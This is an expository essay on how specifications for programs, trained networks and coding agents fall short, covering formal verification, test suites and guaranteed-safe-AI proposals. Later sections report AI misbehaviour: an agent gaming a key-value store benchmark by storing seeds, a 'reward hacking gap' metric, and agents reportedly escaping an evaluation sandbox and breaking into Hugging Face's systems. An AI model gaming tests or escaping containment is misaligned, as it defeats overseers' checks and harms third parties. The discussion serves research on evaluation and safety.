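Another way to look for weak specifications is to make copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small error. The verifier then checks whether each mutant meets the specification. If many do, the specification is probably too weak. Michels and colleagues also used faulty copies of their bird program, but to check whether their test cases could detect errors.

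Misu and colleagues compared their approach with an existing score of this kind, the share of mutants (altered versions of the code) that fail verification. For the case-swapping method, the model's poor specification scored 0.36 and an exact one scored 0.94. An exact specification couldn't score 1 because two of the 33 mutants behaved like the original. A specification that required nothing still scored 0.09 because the verifier could not complete an unrelated check on some of the mutants.

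Such failures were common. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27 per cent of the mutants that failed verification did so because the postcondition rejected their output. The rest failed because the verifier ran out of time or found another problem in the changed code. The score still ranked these specifications well, and agreed more closely with the human raters than did the Spec-Harness measure of how well a postcondition rejects wrong outputs. However, it does little to help a developer find the faulty part. Like Spec-Harness, it relies on a trusted original program.

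More specific feedback helps language models repair their specifications. When Misu and colleagues gave the coding agent Codex access to Spec-Harness, the share of methods for which it wrote an adequate specification rose from 60 to 75 per cent in one collection and from 25 to 41 per cent in another. They measured this on tests the agent had not seen. Two other agents also improved, though only one of their four gains was statistically significant. Stronger specifications are harder to prove, so the share of Claude Code's specifications that the verifier accepted fell from 68 to 45 per cent in the second collection.

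An imperfect specification can still be useful. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught about one in eight real bugs in a large collection of Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed.

### When the proof fails

Some specifications are too complicated for a program to evaluate directly, even on a single example. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model prove that such a specification accepts a given output, then ran the proof through Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs.

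They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with an average of 756 right outputs and 10 wrong ones for each problem. Experts spent several person-weeks writing a specification for every problem. Their specification for one sorting problem requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, a clause missing from the weak specification above.

Six language models also wrote specifications. A specification passed if the proving model could show that it accepted every correct output and could not show that it accepted an incorrect one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with specifications that passed on 28.05 per cent of the problems, while DeepSeek-V3.1's passed on 1.22 per cent. Many specifications failed before this test because they were not valid Rocq. The models date from 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would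 do.

The scores are also hard to interpret because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one may mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover isn't good enough. The best proving model could show that the experts' own specifications accepted all the right outputs for only 30.49 per cent of the problems, and it is very unlikely that the experts got more than two thirds of them wrong.

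The test on wrong outputs has the same difficulty. Every specification that passed the test on right outputs also passed this one, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the specifications were precise. But the proving model first judged whether a specification accepted a wrong output, and attempted a proof only if it thought the specification did. If it mistakenly judged that a weak specification rejected a wrong output, the error would have gone unnoticed. Spec-Harness avoids this by counting a wrong output as rejected only if the verifier proves that the specification rejects it.

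### Asking the user about examples

All these tests need a source of correct outputs. Lahiri argues that the user is the only ultimate authority on whether a specification is correct, since nobody else knows what the user wants. A user who can't read formulas may still be able to judge whether an example is correct.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, uses this idea. The user asks for a program in ordinary language, and a language model writes several candidate programs. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates disagree and asks the user about them. For instance, if the user requests the elements that two lists share, TiCoder may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeats.

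In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time when they used TiCoder, up from 40 per cent without it, though the study was small and used benchmark problems. The user's answers to TiCoder can also be reused as tests for later versions of the program.

TiCoder compares the candidates with one another to choose a question, and the user then decides which outputs are right. Because it asks only where the candidates differ, it can miss a mistake they all share. For example, if every candidate returns an empty list when one of the inputs is empty, but the user wanted an error message, TiCoder won't ask about that case. The user's answers may also be mistaken or change over time, like those of the experts who chose wine.

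### Comparing independent translations

If asking people is too expensive, a developer can have a language model translate the same request many times and keep the most common result. This works only if the mistakes differ. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where they don't. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, the model wrote the right specification five times. Eight times it wrote the same wrong specification, which allowed −1 even for lists that do have such a position, so choosing the most common result would select the wrong one.

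To make shared mistakes less likely, Dai and colleagues have the model write in two different formal languages made up for the task. The procedure is:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts the drafts into pieces, which become the vocabulary of two new languages. It cuts them differently for each, so that one language might have a single term for "if the list is empty, then", while the other has separate terms for "if... then" and "the list is empty".
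3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, looks for a specification in one language that means exactly the same as one in the other. The method accepts only specifications with such a match.

They compared this with voting and with round-trip translation, in which a model translates a specification into English and back into logic and keeps it if the meaning has not changed. The problems came from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and LiveCodeBench, which contains harder problems from programming competitions. They counted a specification as correct if it passed tests on right outputs and rejected at least one wrong output from every faulty program. The table gives averages over three model settings.

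| Method | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were correct | HumanEval+: problems with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were correct | LiveCodeBench: problems with an accepted specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 58% | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Round-trip translation | 55% | 65% | 29% | 52% |
| Two languages | 67% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

The two-language method was the most reliable, but it left most problems without a specification. Dai and colleagues defend this caution because a wrong specification can let a faulty program through, whereas a developer who gets no specification knows the problem is unresolved. That is a reasonable trade, but a developer still could not simply trust the accepted specifications, since a third of those for the easier problems and about two fifths of those for the harder ones were wrong.

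The new languages reduced shared mistakes without eliminating them. When two specifications for a HumanEval+ problem were both wrong, they contained the same mistake 25.2 per cent of the time if the model had written both in ordinary logic, and 21.9 per cent if it had written them in the two new languages. On LiveCodeBench the rate fell from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent. The same model still writes everything, and both languages come from the same drafts.

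The check compares two translations that start from the same request, and no person takes part. It therefore cannot detect anything the user forgot to mention.

Disagreement can be more informative. One HumanEval problem is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. In one new language, eight of the ten specifications required "false" in that case, while in the other all ten required "true". The benchmark's own solution returns "true", but either is a sensible reading of the text. More translations would not settle which answer the user wants, so someone has to ask.

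### A correct proof of an easier theorem

A mathematical proof does not depend on physical conditions, but it can still miss the intended problem if the formal statement is wrong. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which a website now collects. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) told a forum for Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* that the AI system Aristotle had proved problem 124 by itself. Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that there seemed to be an issue with the formal statement, and that someone who knew Erdős's problems should first confirm that the statement was correct.

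The proof was of an easier theorem than the one Erdős had in mind. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explains that Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave the problem to Aristotle, which found a proof within hours.

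Alexeev said he believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on the website, and slightly stronger. If he was right, the main fault was in the English text, and Erdős had put it there himself. In that case, comparing the Lean statement with the text would not have revealed it, and two independent translators could have agreed perfectly. Someone had to compare the text with what Erdős was trying to ask, and his third paper was better evidence of that. The easy proof was useful because it gave people a reason to make that comparison.

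Mathematicians can make this comparison easier by translating a formal proof into ordinary mathematical language. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 728, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. Sothanaphan translated the result and its proof so that people who don't read Lean can compare what the system proved with the question.

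For another problem, number 367, Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, he did this "to guard against AI exploits". This is a sensible division of labour because Lean can check the proof, so a mathematician has to get only the statement right, which is usually far shorter.

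## Systems that learn and agents that search: specifications in data, rewards and tests

Nobody has managed to write a formal statement of what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers who want a car to recognise pedestrians collect thousands of photographs, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and run a learning program on the result. The program adjusts the parameters of a neural network, which are the numbers inside it, until the network's outputs mostly match the marks.

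The argument about two gaps still applies, even though no expert stated a rule and no knowledge engineer recorded one. The developers had to tell the program which answers were right, and whatever they used for this served as a specification. Here it was a set of labels, but it could also be a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, or a suite of tests.

### Labels

In the notation of Knauf and colleagues, a labelled photograph is an input paired with an output, and a training set is a finite collection of such pairs. Collecting pairs avoids some of the trouble knowledge engineers had. A radiologist who can't say why a shadow looks suspicious can still label it. Compton and Jansen thought that experts make up their reasons for the occasion, but this matters much less when experts only have to supply labels.

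Learning from examples does not avoid the second gap, because labels record the expert's answers only for the cases she labelled. Take again a task with 20 yes-or-no inputs, which have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and suppose she labels 10,000 of them "yes" or "no". Either answer remains possible for each of the other 1,038,576, so 2^1,038,576 different functions agree with all her labels, and at most one of them agrees with her about every combination. The learning program arrives at one because of tendencies built into its design, such as giving similar inputs the same answer. These tendencies often work well, but the expert did not choose them.

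Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a program that learns to predict which behaviour people will accept might match every judgement on record and still predict wrongly in new cases.

Suppose someone trains a network on labelled photographs of frozen ponds, and all the safe ponds happen to have been photographed in sunshine. "Thick ice is safe" and "ice under a blue sky is safe" fit the labels equally well. The person who labelled the photographs knows the sky is irrelevant, but the labels don't record this. This is the second gap again, with examples missing instead of rules. Photographs of safe ponds on dull days would help, but somebody has to think of taking them, just as somebody had to think of boiled fowl in an Asian style.

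Labels pass on the experts' mistakes too. If the foragers Ann and Ben label mushrooms using their old guidebook, which lists two poisonous kinds as edible, the network will learn the same error. The first gap is then at least as wide as before. But labels can come from outcomes instead of opinions. Developers can label a mammogram with the result of a later biopsy, and a network trained on such labels might pick up a sign of cancer that no radiologist knows. Learning can then narrow the first gap, which recording the experts' rules could never do. However, these outcomes are often missing for women who were not recalled for further tests.

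### Rewards and tests

Krentsel and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that is rewarded for collecting dust. Suppose a room contains 50 grams of dust and the robot gets a point per gram. Cleaning the room once earns 50 points, but the robot can earn another 50 each time it tips the dust back onto the floor and collects it again. Everyone who worked on the robot knew that the aim was a clean floor, so its omission from the reward belongs to the second gap.

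This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Reward hacking makes an omission in the measure more dangerous than one in a rule. The wine program's faulty rule for fowl does harm only when a diner orders a dish that the rule gets wrong. A program that learns from rewards tries many behaviours and keeps those that score best, so it is likely to find the omission even if ordinary use would seldom expose it.

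The first gap can also affect a reward. Suppose every cardiologist believes lower blood pressure is always better, and a hospital rewards a program for lowering it. If the cardiologists are wrong about very low pressures, the program may do exactly what they wanted and still harm the patients.

Test suites are now the usual specification for coding agents, language models that write, run and revise programs. SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, is a well-known example. Krentsel and colleagues report that screening removed some problems that had vague descriptions or whose tests rejected valid solutions. Even in the screened version, 7.8 per cent of the solutions counted as correct failed tests written by the software's developers. The benchmark's tests could therefore be too strict or too lenient, like the sorting specifications discussed earlier.

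Keeping some tests hidden from an agent can help detect whether it has fitted its program to the tests it can see. *SpecBench* (2026) uses visible tests that check each feature of a program and hidden tests that check combinations of features. For a spreadsheet program, visible tests might check sorting and formulas separately, while a hidden test sorts a sheet that contains formulas. If an agent's program passes 95 per cent of the visible tests and 70 per cent of the hidden ones, the difference is 25 percentage points. *SpecBench* calls this difference the "reward hacking gap". The name seems too strong, because an agent that wasn't good enough to make the features work together would produce the same difference.

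### Proving something about a pedestrian detector

Labels and tests cover only the cases they contain, while a proof could cover every input but requires a formal specification of what to prove. The computer scientists Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry use "verified AI" to mean the goal of building AI systems that provably meet mathematical requirements. One of their examples is a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects an obstacle in the camera image. Proving that the network is accurate would require a formal definition of every kind of road user, which may be impossible to write. Replacing the network with a hand-written program would not help, because proving it accurate would require the same definition.

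They suggest starting with the whole car instead. The requirement to keep a safe distance from other objects is fairly easy to formalise, and engineers can work back from it to what the detector has to do. For instance, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. If detection takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before it brakes. So the network has to report anything solid within 35 metres, whether or not it is a pedestrian.

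This makes the specification simpler, but it still depends on assumptions about the environment. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 60 metres to stop, and a proof based on 35 has the same weakness as the landing logic at Warsaw. The engineers also still need to specify which camera images show something solid within 35 metres.

Most proofs about networks that classify images therefore concern a substitute, known as local robustness. Let N(x) be the class that the network gives to image x, and let x_i be the i-th number in the image, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1. For a chosen image x and a small number ε, the property is:

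for every image x′, if |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i, then N(x′) = N(x)

This property means that the network's answer stays the same if every number in the image changes by at most ε. People want this because networks sometimes change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice. But the property doesn't require the answer to be right, so a network that labels every image "cat" satisfies it. A verifier can instead check that the network gives the correct class, but then the specification depends on a person's label for each image.

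Just increasing ε doesn't make the property more useful. If ε is 0.5, every image counts as a small alteration of a uniform mid-grey one, so a network that satisfied the property for every image would have to give them all the same class. But a small ε leaves out most changes that matter on a road. Sifakis gives the example of a stop sign partly covered in snow, which people easily recognise. The snow changes some pixel values far more than ε allows, so a proof of local robustness doesn't apply.

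### How large a network a prover can handle

A neural network is hard to understand, but as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, it follows a precise sequence of instructions, much like a program. One common proof method calculates the range of values each part of the network can produce. Suppose a neuron, one of the network's calculating units, computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output then lies between 0.6 and 1.1. If the network changes its answer only when this output falls below 0.5, no input in those ranges can change the answer. When the calculated range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

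Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems on which seven tools competed. The smallest network had about 100 parameters and the largest 138 million. These are some of the properties that the tools tried to prove or refute:

| What the network does | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
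| Estimates how long an aircraft component will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate falls in an expected range when the sensor readings lie in given ranges |
| Helps a computer system, for example by finding records in a database | 33,000 to 37 million | The error in the predicted position of a record stays within a limit |
| Generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | A second network's estimate of the distance is close to the one requested |
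| Classifies small photographs using a transformer, the design behind most language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays correct when each number in the image changes by at most 1/255 |
| Classifies larger photographs | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the 150,528 numbers in the image do not alter the class |

These properties differ greatly in how much information they give about the right answer. The database determines where a record is, so nobody has to rely on an expert or a substitute for one. The image generator is at the other extreme because its specification contains another trained network. If that network estimates distances incorrectly, a proof would show only that the two networks are consistent with each other.

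Scale is also a limitation. The transformers were deliberately made shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, because full-sized ones are so difficult to verify. Both classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. The verification problem with 138 million parameters concerned a single older design, whereas large language models have many billions of parameters.

The tools themselves can make mistakes. The organisers usually didn't know the correct result in advance, so when two tools gave different results, the organisers accepted a reported violation only if the tool had produced an input that violated the property. Tools gained 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

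Research in 2026 has widened the range of problems the tools can be tried on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) cites methods for networks that process graphs and for checking the effects of changes to a network's parameters. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses techniques developed for training to split a large model among processors. Sasaki (2026) reports on a companion competition that examines neural networks as parts of larger systems, where the network's output affects its next input. This is closer to the question about the whole car, but it requires a mathematical description of how the rest of the system behaves.

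For language models, even specifying the inputs is difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a claim about every text up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 items, there are about 10^47 texts of exactly ten items, and a verifier that can only run the model and observe its answers may have to try them all. The paper concludes that verification needs a more structured set of inputs, such as texts that follow a simple grammar. A verifier that examines the model's internal calculations doesn't have to try each input, as the image tools show, but someone would still have to define formally what makes a reply to any of these texts acceptable.

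The competitions show that Sifakis was too sweeping when he wrote in 2023 that only testing could validate neural networks. But better provers don't remove the other problem he raised, which is that the standard for an image classifier has to be a human judge, and for a chatbot even the judge's criteria are subjective.

### The framework of 2026

Krentsel and colleagues apply a version of the two-gap argument to coding agents. An agent revises its program until an evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts it. The evaluator uses a recorded set of requirements and a model of the environment in which the program will run. This arrangement leaves room for three kinds of mismatch:

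- The requirement gap is the difference between what the stakeholders want and the recorded requirements. Stakeholders are the people with authority to accept or reject the program's behaviour.
- The model gap is the difference between the real world and the model of the environment.
- The evaluation gap exists if the evaluator accepts a program that breaks a recorded requirement under conditions that the model includes.

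A proof can close the evaluation gap if the proof checker is sound. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed in a changing world, though they allow exceptions for tightly bounded tasks such as adding two 8-bit numbers. They cite Smith, Fetzer, Polanyi and the book on MYCIN, but not the papers by Knauf and colleagues.

The requirement gap resembles the second gap, but the model gap is not the same as the first, as the following cases show.

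| What went wrong | Knauf and colleagues | Krentsel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts knew the answer for input e, but the specification had another | Second gap | Requirement gap |
| The designers at Warsaw relied on a false assumption about landings | Outside the notation, which takes the inputs as given | Model gap |
| Every specialist recommends a drug that does not work | First gap | Depends on what the stakeholders want and what they recorded |
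| The tests missed a breach of a written requirement | Neither gap, because verification failed | Evaluation gap |

The useless drug shows the main difference. Knauf and colleagues compare experts with a target that exists whether or not anyone knows it. Krentsel and colleagues compare the requirements with what stakeholders want, and they define misbehaviour as behaviour that the stakeholders reject. If the stakeholders are specialists who want the program to prescribe this drug, prescribing it is not misbehaviour. If they want patients to recover, the program does not do what they want, and the belief that the drug works is an error in the model of the world. Krentsel and colleagues' framework can therefore represent the first gap only if somebody describes the intent as a goal and not as the means that experts currently favour.

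The model gap can also exist when engineers know how customers will use a program but still test it on something simpler. In the older terms, this case belongs to the second gap, because the knowledge never reached the specification.

### The store that didn't keep the data

Krentsel and colleagues take their main example from an earlier project by the same group, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). In that project, agents built key-value stores, which are programs that save a value under a key and return it when a client requests that key. One agent planned the design, another wrote the code, and the evaluation measured correctness and speed over as many as 50 rounds.

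In one run, the agent made no progress for about 12 rounds, then the speed suddenly rose about sixfold. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The benchmark created each value from the key and a short number called a seed. The agent's program stored only the 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a client asked for it.

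A simplified benchmark shows why the store passed its tests. Suppose the benchmark always saves the value 7k + 2 under key k. It saves 37 under key 5, reads key 5 and gets 37 back, so the test passes. But the store has only calculated 7 × 5 + 2, and it will still return 37 if a customer saves a telephone number under key 5.

In the paper's sample specification, 250 million values of 100 bytes each would take 25 gigabytes, but the memory limit is 8 gigabytes. The same number of 16-byte seeds takes only 4 gigabytes, so the seeds fit in memory and the program can avoid slow reads from disk.

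Krentsel and colleagues find both outer gaps here. They say the requirements omitted the need to preserve whatever values clients supply, and the model used predictable values although real ones are arbitrary. The second diagnosis is convincing, but the first is doubtful. The sample specification in the earlier paper already requires a read to return the last value written. If the run used a similar requirement, the store violated it for almost every value outside the benchmark. Such a requirement would let the store calculate the value instead of keeping it, but a client who always gets the right value back has no reason to care.

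Comparing the possible repairs supports this. If the developers had only added the requirement "the store must keep the values it receives", the tests would still have passed, although the new sentence might have helped someone reading the code. Using unpredictable values would have made the tests fail at once, even with the requirements unchanged. Liu and colleagues recommend this second repair, together with checks such as restarting the store to see whether the data survive.

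A proof could have caught this error too. Sixteen bytes can distinguish 2^128 values, but there are 2^800 possible values of 100 bytes, so no program can recover all of them from 16-byte seeds. Any attempt to prove that the store returns every 100-byte value a client saves would therefore have failed. Whether the failure is a model gap or an evaluation gap depends on whether the environment model included all values or only the benchmark's. Either way, the example is weaker evidence for the limits of proof than it first appears.

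Liu and colleagues describe a clearer case of a missing requirement. They gave an agent a memory limit of 8 gigabytes, and it built a store that used all of it while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of the start of the evaluation. The specification did not require the agent to leave some memory free because the writer assumed that any sensible design would. That assumption is an example of what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but don't. After the researchers added a field for spare memory, the agent left about 15 per cent free.

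In another run, the agent used each key directly as a position in a table, which was very fast because the keys in the test data were closely spaced whole numbers. With most other keys, the store would have returned wrong results. But Liu and colleagues say this design would be legitimate if the customer's keys had this pattern and the specification included that fact. Nobody can therefore tell from the code alone whether the design is a clever optimisation or a reward hack.

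They later added an auditing agent that reads the code, looks for such tricks and writes new tests. The finished stores passed the auditor's tests and were faster than the best existing ones on all 18 specifications, by a factor of up to 4.6. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests does not show a store is ready for customers. A person noticed the sixfold gain, and an auditor that works from the same documents as the programmer may miss the same problems the programmer does.

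Reward hacking can affect systems outside the program under test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Krentsel and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to obtain the evaluation's solutions. In their terms, part of the problem was a model gap, because the environment was not isolated as the evaluation required.

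### Guarantees about AI systems in the world

Some researchers want to extend proof from particular properties of a network to the effects of an AI system on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such a system should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers. Their proposal has three components:

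- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

This has the same form as Jackson and Zave's turnstile argument, with the world model replacing the environment assumptions. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does.

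In one of the 2025 competition's problems, for example, the tools try to prove that a neural network controller keeps a small four-rotor aircraft stable from any starting point in a certain region. To make the proof manageable, the researchers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof therefore applies to the real aircraft only as far as the imitation is accurate.

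Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone cannot give enough confidence. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave differently when it detects a test. They slightly overstate what testing can show when they write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower, the car would have to cover about three million miles without a failure.

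They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while modern bridges fail at a rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. They attribute the improvement to better theory. The comparison supports the use of mathematical models, but engineers could correct theirs using long experience of real bridges. Unlike bridges, AI agents can also search for conditions that their designers overlooked.

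The specification is hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a system that must never take an action likely to cause harm to a person, and concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general. A year earlier, Sifakis had gone further and called the idea of aligning AI with human values unfounded, arguing that we don't understand how people weigh their values when they make decisions.

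Dalrymple and colleagues answer that developers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting, and can use several specifications or a range of them. A specification that only rules out certain harms is also much easier to write than one that describes everything a good assistant should do. If a system has to satisfy ten draft definitions of harm, any one of them can rule out a dangerous action. But a strict set of drafts may also rule out useful actions, and if all ten writers forget harms that take years to appear, none of the drafts will cover those harms.

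The world model raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to be cautious by allowing for more than will actually happen. In the turnstile example, a cautious model would allow visitors to crawl under the barrier. Then no controller could guarantee that everyone pays, and the zoo would learn that it needs a different barrier. Caution is useful there, but if a traffic model allowed other drivers to do anything, almost every journey would count as unsafe and the verifier could never approve a car.

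Developers could instead train a world model on recordings of the real world. Krentsel and colleagues accept that this can narrow the model gap, but note that someone must then check the trained model against reality. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) adds that accurate predictions are not enough to show that such a model is safe to use. One reason is that a planning program picks the plan that its model rates highest. If the model rates 9,990 of 10,000 possible plans correctly but wrongly rates the other ten as excellent, it is 99.9 per cent accurate, yet the program may well choose one of those ten.

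A partial reply is to measure how wrong the model can be and leave a margin for that error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which programs learned world models with a measurable error, and proposes agents that keep checking and correcting their models as they act. This would improve on a model of unknown accuracy. But the error is still measured in situations the agent has met, so a guarantee about new situations also requires assuming that they are similar enough.

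In 2026 the programme remains largely a plan for combining parts that exist separately. Verifiers can prove narrow properties of fairly small networks, but *Foundation World Models* still describes learned models suitable for proof as a "vision". Yu's review likewise treats the link between a model's measured behaviour and its safety in actual use as not yet established. The proposal looks most practical where engineers can already describe a system's surroundings well, as with a controller in a power station. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody has yet produced a specification of harm or a model of the world good enough to make the guarantee useful.

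## When the gap can be closed and how far it can be narrowed

A guarantee about an AI system could depend on any of three claims about the gap between its specification and what the domain requires: that there is no gap, that somebody has certified there is none, or that the gap is no larger than a stated amount. These claims are easy to confuse. A novice could write a wine list that happens to suit every dinner, even though nobody could prove that it does. If a restaurant knows that its program chooses the wrong wine for boiled fowl, there is certainly a gap, but the restaurant can bound the damage by finding out how often people order the dish.

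### Tasks that a definition settles

Certification is possible for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, each between 0 and 255. Krentsel and colleagues suppose that the customer's only requirement is that the circuit output (x + y) mod 256, the remainder after dividing the sum by 256, for every pair of inputs x and y. So 100 + 100 gives 200, but 200 + 100 gives 44. There are only 65,536 possible pairs, and the rules of Boolean logic determine what the circuit does with each. The specification covers every possible input, and nobody has to consult an expert.

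This works because Krentsel and colleagues stipulated what the customer wants. A shop that used the circuit to add prices would charge 44 pence for goods worth 300 pence. The circuit would still match its specification, but the specification would be wrong for the shop.

Adding a requirement about speed reopens the question even for the original customer. A simple adder works like a person adding on paper, one column at a time, and to add 255 and 1 it has to carry through all eight columns. If each column takes one nanosecond, the answer is ready after eight nanoseconds, and a computer that reads it after ten correctly gets 0. If heat slows each column to 1.3 nanoseconds, the answer takes 10.4, and the computer may get 128 because the last column has not changed yet.

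Engineers can't work out the effect of heat on a chip from the definition of addition, so they have to measure some chips and argue that others, at other temperatures, will behave similarly. They can leave a margin, perhaps by waiting 20 nanoseconds to read the answer, but this only makes an error less likely. Krentsel and colleagues point out that power consumption and faults would raise the same problem.

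The rules of chess also settle a task by definition, because whether a move is legal depends only on the rules and the game so far. The specification has to include the earlier moves, since a player may not castle if the king has moved and come back, and the board alone doesn't show that. A specification that includes those moves can match the target exactly.

A specification for perfect play is also short. A program must never choose a move that turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. Grandmasters don't know which moves those are, but the specification doesn't depend on what they know. However, nobody can check whether a program meets it in every position.

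Tax is a borderline case. Suppose the tax rate is zero on the first 10,000 pounds of taxable income and 20 per cent on the rest. Someone with 30,000 pounds owes 4,000, and a program that calculates this is much like the adder, provided the law also specifies how to round. But somebody has to decide what counts as taxable income. Whether a consultant may deduct a dinner with a friend who is also a client depends on facts about the dinner and on how a court would read the statute.

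A developer can therefore close the gap for one part of a tax program and leave it open for another. If the user enters the taxable income and the program does the arithmetic, a proof can cover everything the program does. The developer must then assume that the user judged the dinner correctly, and this environment assumption may be false.

An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. Developers who want a faster version of their software can require it to behave exactly as the old one does, so they don't have to write down every detail. Krentsel and colleagues note two weaknesses. Tests compare the versions only on the inputs tried, so if no test saves a 4-megabyte value, nobody knows what the new version does with one. The old program may also be wrong, and an exact copy of the wine program would still recommend a red with boiled fowl.

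### Why a fuller model does not end the argument

Outside such tasks, Krentsel and colleagues argue, a fuller specification or a more detailed model of the world can never make us certain that a gap is closed. Suppose that after the accident at Warsaw, engineers added crosswinds to their model of a landing. A colleague could ask whether the model should also include worn tyres. If they added tyres, she could ask about the depth of water on the runway. No calculation within the model can show whether something important is missing, because the calculation uses only what the model contains.

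Requirements have the same problem. To be sure that a specification allows only behaviour that people would accept, developers would have to ask them to judge every behaviour in all the circumstances that matter. A complete list of those circumstances would be a complete model of the world. Developers could instead test the system in the real world, but some conditions, such as large power failures and break-ins, are too rare or dangerous to test. The world also changes after testing, sometimes because people respond to the system.

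This argument rules out certification in an open domain, if "certification" means proof that nothing relevant is missing. It doesn't affect the adder, because the definition of the task excludes everything else. The engineers' work on crosswinds could still be worthwhile. Their new model could correctly predict landings that the old one got wrong, and they could confirm this by comparing both models' predictions with recorded flights. Their colleague can always ask what else is missing, but the answer may increasingly be something that seldom matters. However, the engineers might model crosswinds badly and make the predictions worse.

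The argument also does not rule out setting an upper limit on how often the system fails. Testers can estimate a failure rate without a complete list of causes. A random sample of real landings will include worn tyres and wet runways about as often as they occur, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

### What 345 clean tests would show

Knauf and colleagues based their cost estimate for a panel on 345 test cases. Suppose that a system passes all 345. If p is its chance of failing on any one case, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^345. With p at 2 per cent, that would happen only about once in a thousand such tests. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians commonly set the chance at 5 per cent:

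(1 − p)^345 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/345) ≈ 0.0086

So at 95 per cent confidence the failure rate is below about 0.87 per cent, and the usual shortcut, 3/345, gives the same figure. This limit covers failures from both gaps and from coding errors, but it holds only if the cases were a random sample of real use and the judge recognised every failure.

If the judge misses half the failures, the chance that a case produces a recognised failure is only p/2, so the limit on p doubles to about 1.7 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a general correction for an imperfect judge, such as a language model that grades another model's answers. Let q1 be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q0 the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then:

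true accuracy = (measured accuracy + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

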